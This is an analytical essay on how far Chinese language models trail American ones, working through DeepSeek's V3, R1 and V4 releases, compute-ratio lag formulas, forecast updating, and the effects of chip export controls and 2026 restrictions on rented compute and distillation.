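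Epoch AI's 90% interval for V3, from 128.6 to 135.6, is twice as wide as its interval for R1, from 137.3 to 140.8. If V3's true score were at the low end, GPT-4o would already have been slightly better, and V3's lag would exceed seven months. R1's interval lies just below o1's, which starts at 140.9. R1 therefore came close to o1 on this index but did not match it, although the two models scored equally in mathematics.

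At its release, V3 was 9.5 points behind o1. R1 cut the gap to 3 points 25 days later, with about 5% more GPU-hours. DeepSeek's updated R1 came within a point of o1's score in May 2025, four months after the original R1. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking became the first Chinese model to exceed o1's score in July, which makes China's forward-looking lag at R1's release about six months.

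## What the DeepSeek releases implied for estimates of the lag

In 2023 and early 2024, most published estimates put Chinese language models about two or three years behind American ones. DeepSeek then released V3, which was only three to six months behind, and R1, which was one to four months behind. Analysts disagreed about whether the older estimates had overstated the effect of compute, understated algorithmic progress, or were wrong about how many chips China's best developers had.

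### Estimates before V3

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) concluded in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China trailed by "years, not months". They cited weak products such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, strict censorship rules and Chinese developers' habit of reworking foreign research. They also reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken with believed their country was at least two or three years behind. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an Asterisk interview from the same year, Jeffrey Ding said Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on benchmarks.

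A year later, executives were giving similar figures. Le (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post that Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, put the lag at two years in April 2024. In May, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt put it at two to three years and cited China's shortage of chips, according to AIM's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, gave a much shorter estimate that September. NBC Chicago quotes him as saying that the top Chinese models were six to nine months behind and weaker ones about 15 months.

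Neither Tsai nor Lee calculated the lag from a compute ratio. On Epoch AI's index, the lag peaked at 14 months just before May 2024, so Tsai's estimate of about two years was about ten months too long when he gave it. Lee's estimate was close to the long-run average of seven months. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, anyone who still believed Tsai had to cut their estimate by about a year and a half, while anyone who believed Lee had to cut theirs by a few months at most.

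Opinion shifted quickly after the DeepSeek releases. In April 2025, Stanford University's AI Index showed Chinese models nearly matching US models on two important benchmarks where they had trailed by double digits, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025).

### Five explanations

Analysts explained DeepSeek's short lag in five ways. Each makes a different claim about the formula's inputs, and more than one can be right.

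| Explanation | What it claims about the formula | What it predicted for 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute matters less than analysts thought | Chinese developers need much less compute for the same capability, so R overstates the gap | The lag stays short or disappears, even if R grows |
| V3 was on trend | Methods improve about fourfold a year for everyone | American companies make the same savings and keep their lead |
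| The controls had not yet bitten | R was still small because DeepSeek had bought its chips earlier | The lag grows once developers need new chips |
| Reasoning training was new and cheap | For a short time, a small budget bought most of the gain | The gap reopens as companies spend more on this stage |
| Controls weigh on the whole ecosystem | R for one training run can be far below the national R | The best models stay close, but China lacks chips for users and experiments |

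### Compute matters less than analysts thought

After R1's release, *DeepSeek's Disruption*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that cutting-edge AI no longer depended exclusively on massive computing resources and advanced chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* presented R1 as proof of how fast China could innovate around American hardware restrictions.

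Before V3 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated in remarks quoted by Heim and Huang that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two due to less efficient use of data. At the example rates, in which effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a fourfold disadvantage adds almost seven months to the lag even if both sides have the same number of chips. V3 suggests that DeepSeek had removed much of this disadvantage, but that alone would not make it more efficient than the best foreign developers.

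DeepSeek's later models allow a better test of whether compute still matters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for V4 Pro. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3 took 16 months earlier. V4 Pro lagged the frontier by 8.5 to 10.4 months, compared with 3.4 to 6.2 for V3. This suggests that compute still matters, because otherwise V4 Pro should have been at least as close to the frontier as V3.

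The formula predicts about the same increase in the lag as the four to five months measured. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, or 8.5-fold over 16 months. DeepSeek's training compute grew threefold, which left it about 2.9 times further behind the trend. With methods also improving threefold a year, that adds 4.7 months to the lag. The match is partly luck, because V4 also had problems that had little to do with the size of its training run.

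The next model is better evidence for efficiency. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the base version of this September 2026 model matches V4 Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5–10% better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. The model uses up to 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, less than half of V4 Pro's. A saving of that size in four to five months corresponds to a seven- to elevenfold reduction per year in the compute needed for the same performance, near Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress. However, DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and its results for V4 Pro were more favorable than the US government's.

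Savings like this do not make compute less valuable, because American companies can use the same published methods on larger clusters. Heim and Huang wrote in January 2025 that Americans should be glad DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

### V3 was on trend

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. His four-step calculation compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

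1. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. V3 was therefore close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.
2. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Amodei calls this a guess. It is higher than the 1.68-fold a year that his team had estimated in 2020 for algorithms alone. In 9 to 12 months, a fourfold yearly decline makes a model three to four times cheaper.
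3. V3 was somewhat weaker than Sonnet, by a factor of about two on the scaling curve. In other words, an American company could have matched V3 with half of Sonnet's budget.
4. Multiplying the two gives an expected saving of six- to eightfold. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" and V3 about $5.6 million, so V3 was on trend at best.

If "a few" means two to five, V3 was four to nine times cheaper than Sonnet, which fits step 4. But step 2 is based on the months up to the essay rather than up to V3's training. Using the 7 to 10 months from step 1 lowers the expected saving to 4.5- to 6.3-fold, so V3 could have been slightly ahead of the trend.

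A more serious objection is that Amodei seems to mix the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, points out that he credits Sonnet with the better coding of the October version but compares release dates using an age that fits the June version. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also compares V3 with the October version, and concedes that V3 trails it on engineering tasks.

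Whether V3 was behind or ahead depends on which version it is compared with. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 1.2 points below the October version and 3.1 points above the June one. Before reasoning models, 6 points corresponded to about a 12-fold increase in effective compute, so V3 was behind the October version by a factor of 1.6 and ahead of the June version by a factor of 3.6.

| V3 compared with | Age difference | V3's position on the scaling curve | Expected saving at fourfold a year |
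|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, as Amodei calculates it | 9–12 months | Behind by a factor of 2 | 6–8 times |
| Sonnet, counting only to V3's training | 7–10 months | Behind by a factor of 2 | 4.5–6.3 times |
| October version | 2 months, by release date | Behind by a factor of 1.6 | 2 times |
| June version | 7–10 months | Ahead by a factor of 3.6 | None |

V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts when compared with either version of Sonnet, as long as the same version is used throughout. Amodei's dates could still be right for the October version if Anthropic built it from the same base model as the June one, but he doesn't say in the essay whether it did. The index is also too imprecise to settle this, because its 90% interval for V3 includes the scores of both Sonnets. V3 was probably ahead of a fourfold trend, but by much less than the headlines about $6 million suggested.

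If V3 was on trend, it was no reason to expect China to overtake the United States. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that DeepSeek's place near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get. He guessed that its reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two to three of what the major American companies had, but he expected the difference between American and Chinese clusters to grow greatly in the next generation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a 14-fold difference between Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2 in November 2026. This fits Amodei's prediction, although the sites belong to different companies from those he compared.

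The effect on the lag is less clear. DeepSeek fell further behind the US frontier, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five months behind in July 2026.

### The controls had not yet bitten

Heim and Huang argued in January 2025 that serious restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them a failure. They wrote that an H800 performed much like an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building some with hundreds of thousands. They argued that the controls would affect Chinese models once those models needed clusters of 100,000 chips.

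On this view, DeepSeek had a short lag because its compute ratio was still small. Amodei guessed a ratio of two to three, which converts to a lag of three to five months at the example rates, about the same as V3's. However, he counted every chip equally. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, most were the much weaker H20s, so the 50,000 chips were worth only about 25,000 H100s. That doubles the ratio to four to six and raises the lag to seven to nine months. Old chips therefore explain much of V3's short lag, but perhaps not all of it.

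DeepSeek's own statements since then suggest that the shortage worsened. In a footnote to its April 2026 announcement of V4, the company said that a lack of high-end compute was limiting how much work V4 Pro could handle, and that the model's price should drop significantly once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume later that year. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), which translates the footnote, also recounts reporting by the Chinese news site 36Kr. According to insiders, DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 and lost time moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips. The company also postponed work on generating images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash.

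Other causes make it hard to say how much of V4's delay came from the controls. DeepSeek had lost researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Liang had once said that money was never the problem, only the embargo on chips, yet by April 2026 the company was looking for outside investors. In ChinaTalk's view, DeepSeek was also under more pressure than its rivals to prove that Chinese chips worked, though it still trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

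As of August 2026, China's overall lag had not grown as predicted. ChinaTalk wrote in April that Chinese models would probably keep falling further behind, because DeepSeek's older Nvidia chips cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers. Three months later, Kimi K3 had a shorter lag than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

One reason the lag has not widened may be that China obtained far more chips than the controls were supposed to allow. RAND estimates that TSMC made about three million processors for Huawei through a front company, equivalent to roughly a million H100s. Such leaks push back the date when the controls should start to widen the lag, but they also make the explanation hard to disprove, because anyone can say after each new Chinese model that the date has not arrived. Heim and Huang's threshold of 100,000 chips is more useful because it can be proved wrong. The largest American runs had reached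 that size by 2025, and through the summer of 2026 the best Chinese developers stayed about as close to the US frontier as before.

### Reasoning training was new and cheap

Amodei found V3 more impressive than R1. He wrote that companies had only just begun using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and were all still spending little on it. At that stage, he argued, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could briefly build good reasoning models if they started from a strong base model. *Anthropic CEO* notes that Anthropic had no reasoning model at the time and so had an interest in making R1 seem minor.

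R1's improvement over V3 supports Amodei's view. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index with about 5% more GPU-hours. At the older rate of 6 points for each 12-fold increase in effective compute, a developer would have needed about 15 times as much for the same gain.

Ordinary progress cannot explain how close R1 came to OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as R1, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. At the example rates, a tenfold difference in compute converts to a lag of 11 months, but R1 was at most 4.3 months behind. The formula would give 4.3 months only if effective compute grew about 600-fold a year. A single large gain that took little compute at both companies is a far more plausible explanation.

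Amodei expected the window to close rapidly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) similarly reported that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening" and listed too little compute for the later training stages among the causes. For V3.2, DeepSeek raised spending on those stages to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training and built over 1,800 practice environments.

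In mathematics, the window stayed open much longer than Amodei predicted. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well as the four-month-old GPT-5, and that a version with fewer limits on the length of its reasoning equalled Google's new Gemini 3.0 Pro. In April 2026, V4 scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, using a system that combined informal reasoning with computer-checked proofs.

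The gap reopened on tasks that are slower or more expensive to train on, such as the US government's hacking challenges, where V4 Pro's score was less than half of GPT-5.5's. DeepSeek also concedes that V4.1 Flash trails much larger models on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge, and that leading closed models handle images better. Cheap reinforcement learning therefore explains R1 well, but it was a poor basis for predicting how long Chinese models would stay close in mathematics.

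Similar windows may open again. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* identifies a possible second break in the trend in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and models became much better at working as agents. Five months later, on DeepSeek's internal test of 30 coding tasks, V4 Pro passed 67% and Opus 4.5 passed 70%, a difference of one task.

### Controls weigh on the whole ecosystem

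Lennart Heim, whose RAND essay argues that export controls constrain an ecosystem more than a single training run, compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but it cannot make as many units or try as many new designs as a rival with ten lines.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to serve users, so assume both countries use 70%. If each also uses 2 units to train its best model, the two training runs use equal compute. But the United States has 28 units left for experiments and China has 1, a much larger gap than the tenfold difference in total compute.

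The same example shows why the best model may not stay competitive. Developers need experiments to find better methods and use released models to generate training data for the next ones. A shortage of chips to run experiments and serve users can therefore delay later models, even if the current training run gets all the chips it needs.

China did not match American models in 2025 on Epoch AI's index, though Heim had predicted in the spring that it probably would. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American and that the lag never fell below four months. Chinese models, including V3.2, came closer on some mathematics tests.

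His prediction about serving users held up better. DeepSeek's footnote about V4 Pro describes a shortage of compute for serving users, and a Chinese technology blogger quoted by ChinaTalk saw the same shortage at Z.ai with GLM-5.1. DeepSeek's research also shows how much serving costs matter to it. V4.1 Flash needs about a quarter as much working memory per token of earlier text as V4 Flash, and it uses half as many parameters to read text as to write it. American companies want cheaper serving too, so these designs are weaker evidence of a Chinese shortage than the footnote.

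Chinese researchers named the same constraint at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, called computing power the most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said the gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. Chinese AI companies stand to gain if Beijing believes they need more chips, but admitting that their products trail American ones can also hurt them.

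Heim also expected the shortage to limit how many Chinese companies could work at the frontier. In the summer of 2026, however, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek each had a model within about eight months of the frontier. They had access to smuggled, rented and imported chips, so their progress does not show how many companies could have kept up under effective controls.

### How far one model should move a forecast

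Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 expected the leader to have ten times as much compute as the follower, with the leader's compute growing fourfold a year and methods improving threefold a year. The formula would have given a lag of 11.1 months. DeepSeek-V3 came out 5.1 months after Llama 3.1 405B, scored higher and used one-eleventh of the compute.

Taken at face value, V3's 11-fold saving in compute over Llama, which was 5.1 months older, implies a rate of about 280-fold a year. V3 also used a sixth as much compute as GPT-4, which was 21 months older, and that implies slightly less than threefold a year. The Llama comparison overstates progress because Llama was inefficient for its time, and the GPT-4 comparison understates it because it does not account for V3's higher score. Depending on the model chosen for comparison, V3 can therefore seem to support almost any rate in the published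 range, and some far outside it.

Bayes' rule shows how much weight the Llama comparison deserves. The forecaster takes a weighted average of the old estimate and the new measurement, using logarithms because the rates multiply:

ln A (new) = ln 3 + w × (ln 280 − ln 3), with w = s² / (s² + n²)

Here s is the forecaster's uncertainty about ln A, and n is the uncertainty of the measurement. If the forecaster was 90% sure that A was between 1.5 and 6, s is 0.42. To find n, the forecaster has to judge how much two models of the same age typically differ in efficiency. If they differ by a factor of about five, the error in the yearly rate is ln 5 divided by 0.425 years, so n is 3.8. The weight w is then only 1.2%, and the estimate of A rises from 3 to 3.2.

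| Range the forecaster was 90% sure of | Typical efficiency difference between models of the same age | New value of A | New lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–6 | 5 times | 3.2 | 10.9 months |
| 1–9 | 5 times | 3.4 | 10.5 months |
| 1.5–6 | 2 times | 4.0 | 10.0 months |
| 1–9 | 2 times | 5.8 | 8.8 months |

The forecast moves by between one week and a little over two months. A fivefold difference is the more realistic assumption, since Grok 3 and R1 differed in efficiency by far more than that. The choice between published rates of efficiency gain can change the forecast more than V3 does. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts efficiency gains at about 400% a year, or fivefold. Using that rate would by itself shorten the lag from 11.1 months to 9.2.

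DeepSeek-V3 probably deserves even less weight, because analysts noticed it for its unusual efficiency. Dozens of less efficient models released that year got no such attention.

V3 is better evidence about the lag itself, which was about five months and which analysts can measure without knowing A. If the forecaster thinks that the 11-month forecast and a single measured lag could each be wrong by about four months, the two deserve equal weight, and their average gives a new estimate of eight months. The forecaster can accept this shorter lag without knowing whether it came from faster algorithmic progress, a smaller compute ratio, quick copying or unusually good engineers. The cause matters for the next forecast, however, because a skilled team may lose its best researchers, while faster algorithmic progress would help every developer.

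Estimating the rate of progress requires many models released over a longer period, because a fivefold difference in efficiency between two models distorts the yearly rate about 44-fold when they are five months apart, but only 2.2-fold when they are two years apart. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year draws on many models, so it should get much more weight than V3. Using it would shorten the forecast lag to 7.5 months.

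## How much of the lag the export controls explain

Chinese developers would probably trail American ones even if they could buy any chip they wanted, so the export controls cause only part of the observed lag. Working out how much they cause requires estimating how much compute Chinese developers would have had without the controls. Plausible estimates of the controls' share range from 20% to 70% of the lag that the compute gap produces. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have spent on chips in an open market.

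### The lag before the controls

In late 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The first controls had only just begun, so they cannot have caused that lead. They also had little effect on Chinese compute over the next year, while Nvidia was still selling A800s and H800s to China. The lag on Epoch AI's index peaked at 14 months just before May 2024, when Chinese developers were probably still training mostly on chips they had bought under the looser rules.

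After that, the controls tightened and the lag shrank. The controls may still have had an effect, because reasoning models and large-scale distillation arrived in the same period, and the lag might have shrunk further without the controls.

Chinese developers also spend much less than US developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lifting the export controls would not give either Chinese company the revenue and investors that funded Anthropic's spending. But spending also depends partly on the controls, because a company has little reason to raise billions of dollars for chips it cannot buy.

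### The counterfactual calculation

Let R be the actual compute ratio and R₀ the ratio without the controls. The lag that the controls cause is the lag at R minus the lag at R₀:

lag due to the controls = ln(R / R₀) / ln(F × A)

If the ratio is 10 and would have been 4 without the controls, the lag is 11.1 months at the example rates, where effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The controls account for 4.4 of those months, and the other 6.7 would exist without them.

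Faster improvement in methods shortens the lag but doesn't change the share caused by the export controls, which is ln(R / R₀) / ln R, or 40% in this example. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the controls would account for 3.0 of the 7.5 months of lag, still 40%.

The AI Futures Project provides two numbers for a more realistic counterfactual. It tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions, and cites public reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together these imply a ratio of US to Chinese compute of 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, in line with recent estimates of the installed stock. Without the controls, the same Chinese budget would buy 60% more compute, and the ratio would be 4. On these figures, the controls cause only 2.3 months of a 9-month lag.

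The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Actual ratio | Assumption about China without the controls | Ratio without the controls | Lag due to the controls | Share of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Cheaper chips, same spending | 4 | 2.3 of 9.0 months | 25% |
| 6.4 | Cheaper chips, twice the spending | 2 | 5.6 of 9.0 months | 63% |
| 10 | Cheaper chips, same spending | 6.3 | 2.3 of 11.1 months | 20% |
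| 10 | 2.5 times the compute | 4 | 4.4 of 11.1 months | 40% |
| 10 | 5 times the compute | 2 | 7.8 of 11.1 months | 70% |

The assumption about spending matters more than the assumed 60% extra cost. At constant spending, the controls would account for 1.3 months of the lag if the true extra cost were 30%, and 3.8 months if it were 120%. Doubling Chinese spending would by itself add 3.3 months to the lag the controls explain. A price difference also understates the effect of a ban, since a company that wanted 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips in one Chinese data centre could not get them legally at any price.

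Without the export controls, the United States would also have had less compute, because chip factories have limited capacity and some of the chips sold to China would have come out of American orders. If the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, moving 10 of the American units to China lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 7 to 3. Giving China 10 newly made units instead lowers it only to 3.5.

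If the export controls explain 20% to 70% of the observed average lag of seven months, they account for about one and a half to five months of it. This conversion is rough because the observed lag also includes effects unrelated to chips, which change the controls' share. In the 10-to-4 example, the controls account for 4.4 months. A six-month delay in learning new methods would lengthen the total lag to 13.8 months, and the controls' share would be 32%. If distillation instead made Chinese compute go three times as far, whether or not the controls existed, the total lag would be 5.8 months and the controls' share would be 76%.

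Since January 2026, Beijing has also caused part of the shortage by holding back approval for H200 imports. The roughly 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong would add about 13% to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expects China to have at the end of the year, and would shorten the lag by a little over half a month. The American controls may still be partly responsible for the holdup, since they are part of the reason Beijing wants to avoid a supplier that Washington can cut off.

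### The measures of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, American companies and the US government restricted both distillation and access to rented compute within a few weeks of each other. The effects on Chinese models should eventually give better evidence than any counterfactual calculation.

The largest change is a rule on rented compute that took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues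 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is a total processing score of 12 million. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

A site with 750 H100s is too small to train a leading model. At the speed DeepSeek and Meta got from each chip, it would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, two thirds of the number used to train DeepSeek V3 in 2024. A Chinese company could still use an unlicensed site for experiments or to serve some of its users. It could not easily split a training run between sites, because the rule counts data centres that share their resources over a network as one.

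Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or until February 17, 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. It also makes it harder for chip designers without US approval to have advanced processors made abroad.

On November 23 the Commerce Department filed a rule adding seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed of Singapore, to a trade blacklist called the Entity List. American companies such as Nvidia now need a licence to sell them technology, and officials will refuse applications by default (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). The rule cites a "significant risk" of diverting chips to unauthorised users but does not state that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny,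 2026, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*). One of the seven, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times.

The crackdown on distillation came from the American developers. It was already under way in July, when Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said the company was closing accounts "on the order of millions" a week, according to Seth. OpenAI and Anthropic became much more aggressive in September, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay that draws on reporting by The Information. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models mark their text with a kind of statistical fingerprint and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Anthropic also linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot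 in September, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's February report had attributed 3.4 million to the company.

### What has happened and what people expect

Many reports about the effects mix things that have happened with things that people in the industry fear. The table separates them.

| Company | What had happened by late November 2026 | What insiders predicted |
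|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and released the smaller GLM-5.4 | Release of GLM-5.5 in the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and began distilling Google's and Meta's models | 12 months or more between major models instead of six, if it loses all overseas compute, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027 |
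| DeepSeek | Researchers discussed the gap internally in October | An American lead of nine months instead of three to six, if distillation ends completely |

The rule on rented compute is very unlikely to have caused Z.ai to miss its November target, because it took effect with less than two weeks of the month left and gave existing data centres until February to comply. A person familiar with the model told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and mentioned the new computing restrictions only as a reason for further delay. Z.ai's delay is therefore early evidence about distillation but almost none about chips. Even the evidence about distillation is weak, since developers often miss release dates and all these accounts come from unnamed insiders.

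Moonshot has more to lose from the chip rule. Most of its Nvidia compute was in data centres outside China, and Parekh reports that this compute was vital to training Kimi K3. If overseas chips make up 80% of Moonshot's compute, losing all of them would cut its compute fivefold and, at the example rates, add almost eight months to its lag. Insiders predict a delay of about six months for Kimi K4.

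The effect on China as a whole should be smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips make up about 24% of Chinese compute. Losing them all would add only 1.3 months to a lag calculated from the national ratio, and losing the smuggled chips as well would add three months in total. Alibaba could partly take Moonshot's place, since its best model was only about half a month further behind the American frontier than Kimi K3 when each came out, although Alibaba also rents compute abroad.

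Chips that Chinese companies give up may go to American ones. Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7% between the end of October and November 24, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, according to figures in The Business Times. A fall over less than a month could have many causes, but this one is consistent with the rule having freed up some chips.

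The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* first reported the nine-month forecast. According to Parekh's account of that report, the DeepSeek researchers were estimating the effect of losing distillation. They made the estimate in October, before the government published its rule, so it does not include the loss of rented compute. Ahmed's "up to nine months" appeared shortly after The Information's report and probably comes from the same estimate, in which case the two are not independent forecasts.

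### Separating compute from distillation

The formula can convert an estimate of distillation's effect on the lag into an equivalent amount of compute. If the lag would grow from between three and six months to nine without distillation, then distillation saves three to six months. At the example rates, that is equivalent to multiplying Chinese compute by 1.9 to 3.5, which agrees with Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold benefit.

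Anthropic's estimate of the effect of distillation is higher than that of DeepSeek's researchers. Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months in July and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. The extra six to nine months imply that distillation helped Chinese labs as much as multiplying their compute by 3.5 to 6.4 would have. Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation, so it has a reason to stress the damage. DeepSeek's researchers were talking among themselves and had less reason to exaggerate, but their estimate reached the public third-hand.

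If Chhabra is right, then in most of the cases calculated above, distillation has shortened the lag by more than the controls have lengthened it. The two effects would then nearly cancel out, so a short observed lag would not show that the controls were weak.

The new measures take effect at different times, which should help to separate the effect of losing distillation from that of losing rented compute. Models that Chinese companies finish between September 2026 and February 2027 will mainly show the loss of distillation, and later ones will show the loss of rented compute as well. Comparing companies could also help, because Moonshot depends on rented compute while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls back much further than Z.ai, the loss of compute is a more likely reason than the loss of distillation.

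A better test would use the models' training compute. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can estimate this when the developer also publishes the number of training tokens. If the next models use less compute than the earlier trend predicts but perform as well as expected for that amount, the shortage of chips explains the longer lag. If their compute keeps growing but they score lower than expected for that compute, the loss of distillation is the better explanation.

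Even this test has problems, because Chinese companies still have the answers they collected before September, and Moonshot has already switched to other American models. DeepSeek also lost time in 2025 moving its training software to Huawei chips. If other companies had similar trouble, the delay would look like a loss of the efficiency they gained from distillation, even though the chip controls had caused it.

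Compute and distillation also depend on each other. A developer that loses access to a stronger model can generate more training data with its own, but this takes chips. Distillation also helps a developer less when its own model is nearly as good as the one it copies. Suppose distillation triples the value of Chinese compute at a ratio of 10, with the controls, but only doubles it at a ratio of 4, without them. The lag is then 5.8 months with the controls and 3.3 without them, so the controls account for 2.5 months, rather than the 4.4 they would account for if distillation helped equally at both ratios.

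Nobody has published a measurement of how much each factor contributed to any one model. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the American contributions to Chinese AI because its influence is plausibly large and American companies can do something about it. *America First*, a newsletter essay written after Kimi K3's release, credits Moonshot's talent and methods as well as its borrowing from American models. It gives only a rough estimate of how much each contributed, made by the researcher Gavin Leech, and does not establish how confident Leech is in it.

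### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Opponents of the controls argue that lengthening the lag now could shorten it later. Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and user feedback it needs to improve. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report, says that experts made this argument about the November measures and that the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term. According to Rhodium Group, the best-known supporter of the view that selling to China keeps it dependent on American compute is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would profit from those sales.

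Some evidence supports the argument. Huawei has become central to China's AI industry. Z.ai's new data centre runs on Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Developers are also finding ways to get more from limited hardware. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match the performance of models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the design saves a great deal of memory, which matters when chips are scarce. The saving in training compute could be much smaller, because it depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token.

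Efficiency gains of this kind have a limited effect on the lag, because Chinese developers publish much of their work and American companies can copy it. To offset a rise in the compute ratio from 4 to 10, Chinese developers would need methods that were 2.5 times as efficient and that their American competitors did not adopt. If the pressure instead sped up algorithmic progress for everyone from threefold to fourfold a year, the lag at a compute ratio of 10 would fall from 11 months to 10.

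The chip figures are less favourable to the argument so far. Huawei's production is growing, but Nvidia's chips still provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's in 2026, according to a figure in Parekh's essay. The Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei's output to fall relative to Nvidia's through 2027, even under generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. According to the AI Futures Project, Huawei's large linked system needs about twice the area of processor and memory silicon to match Nvidia's equivalent, even with Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory. To shorten the lag, China's chip industry would have to grow faster than the US chip supply, and it has not yet done so.

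China might have built up its own chip industry even without controls. Astral Codex Ten describes catching up in chip production as part of a wider Chinese strategy of following closely behind the United States, and notes that China has done this in other industries after starting far behind. When Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing limited imports and pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. If selling chips reliably kept China dependent, Beijing should have found them harder to refuse. Supporters of the argument could reply that the offer came too late, because China had already learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers.

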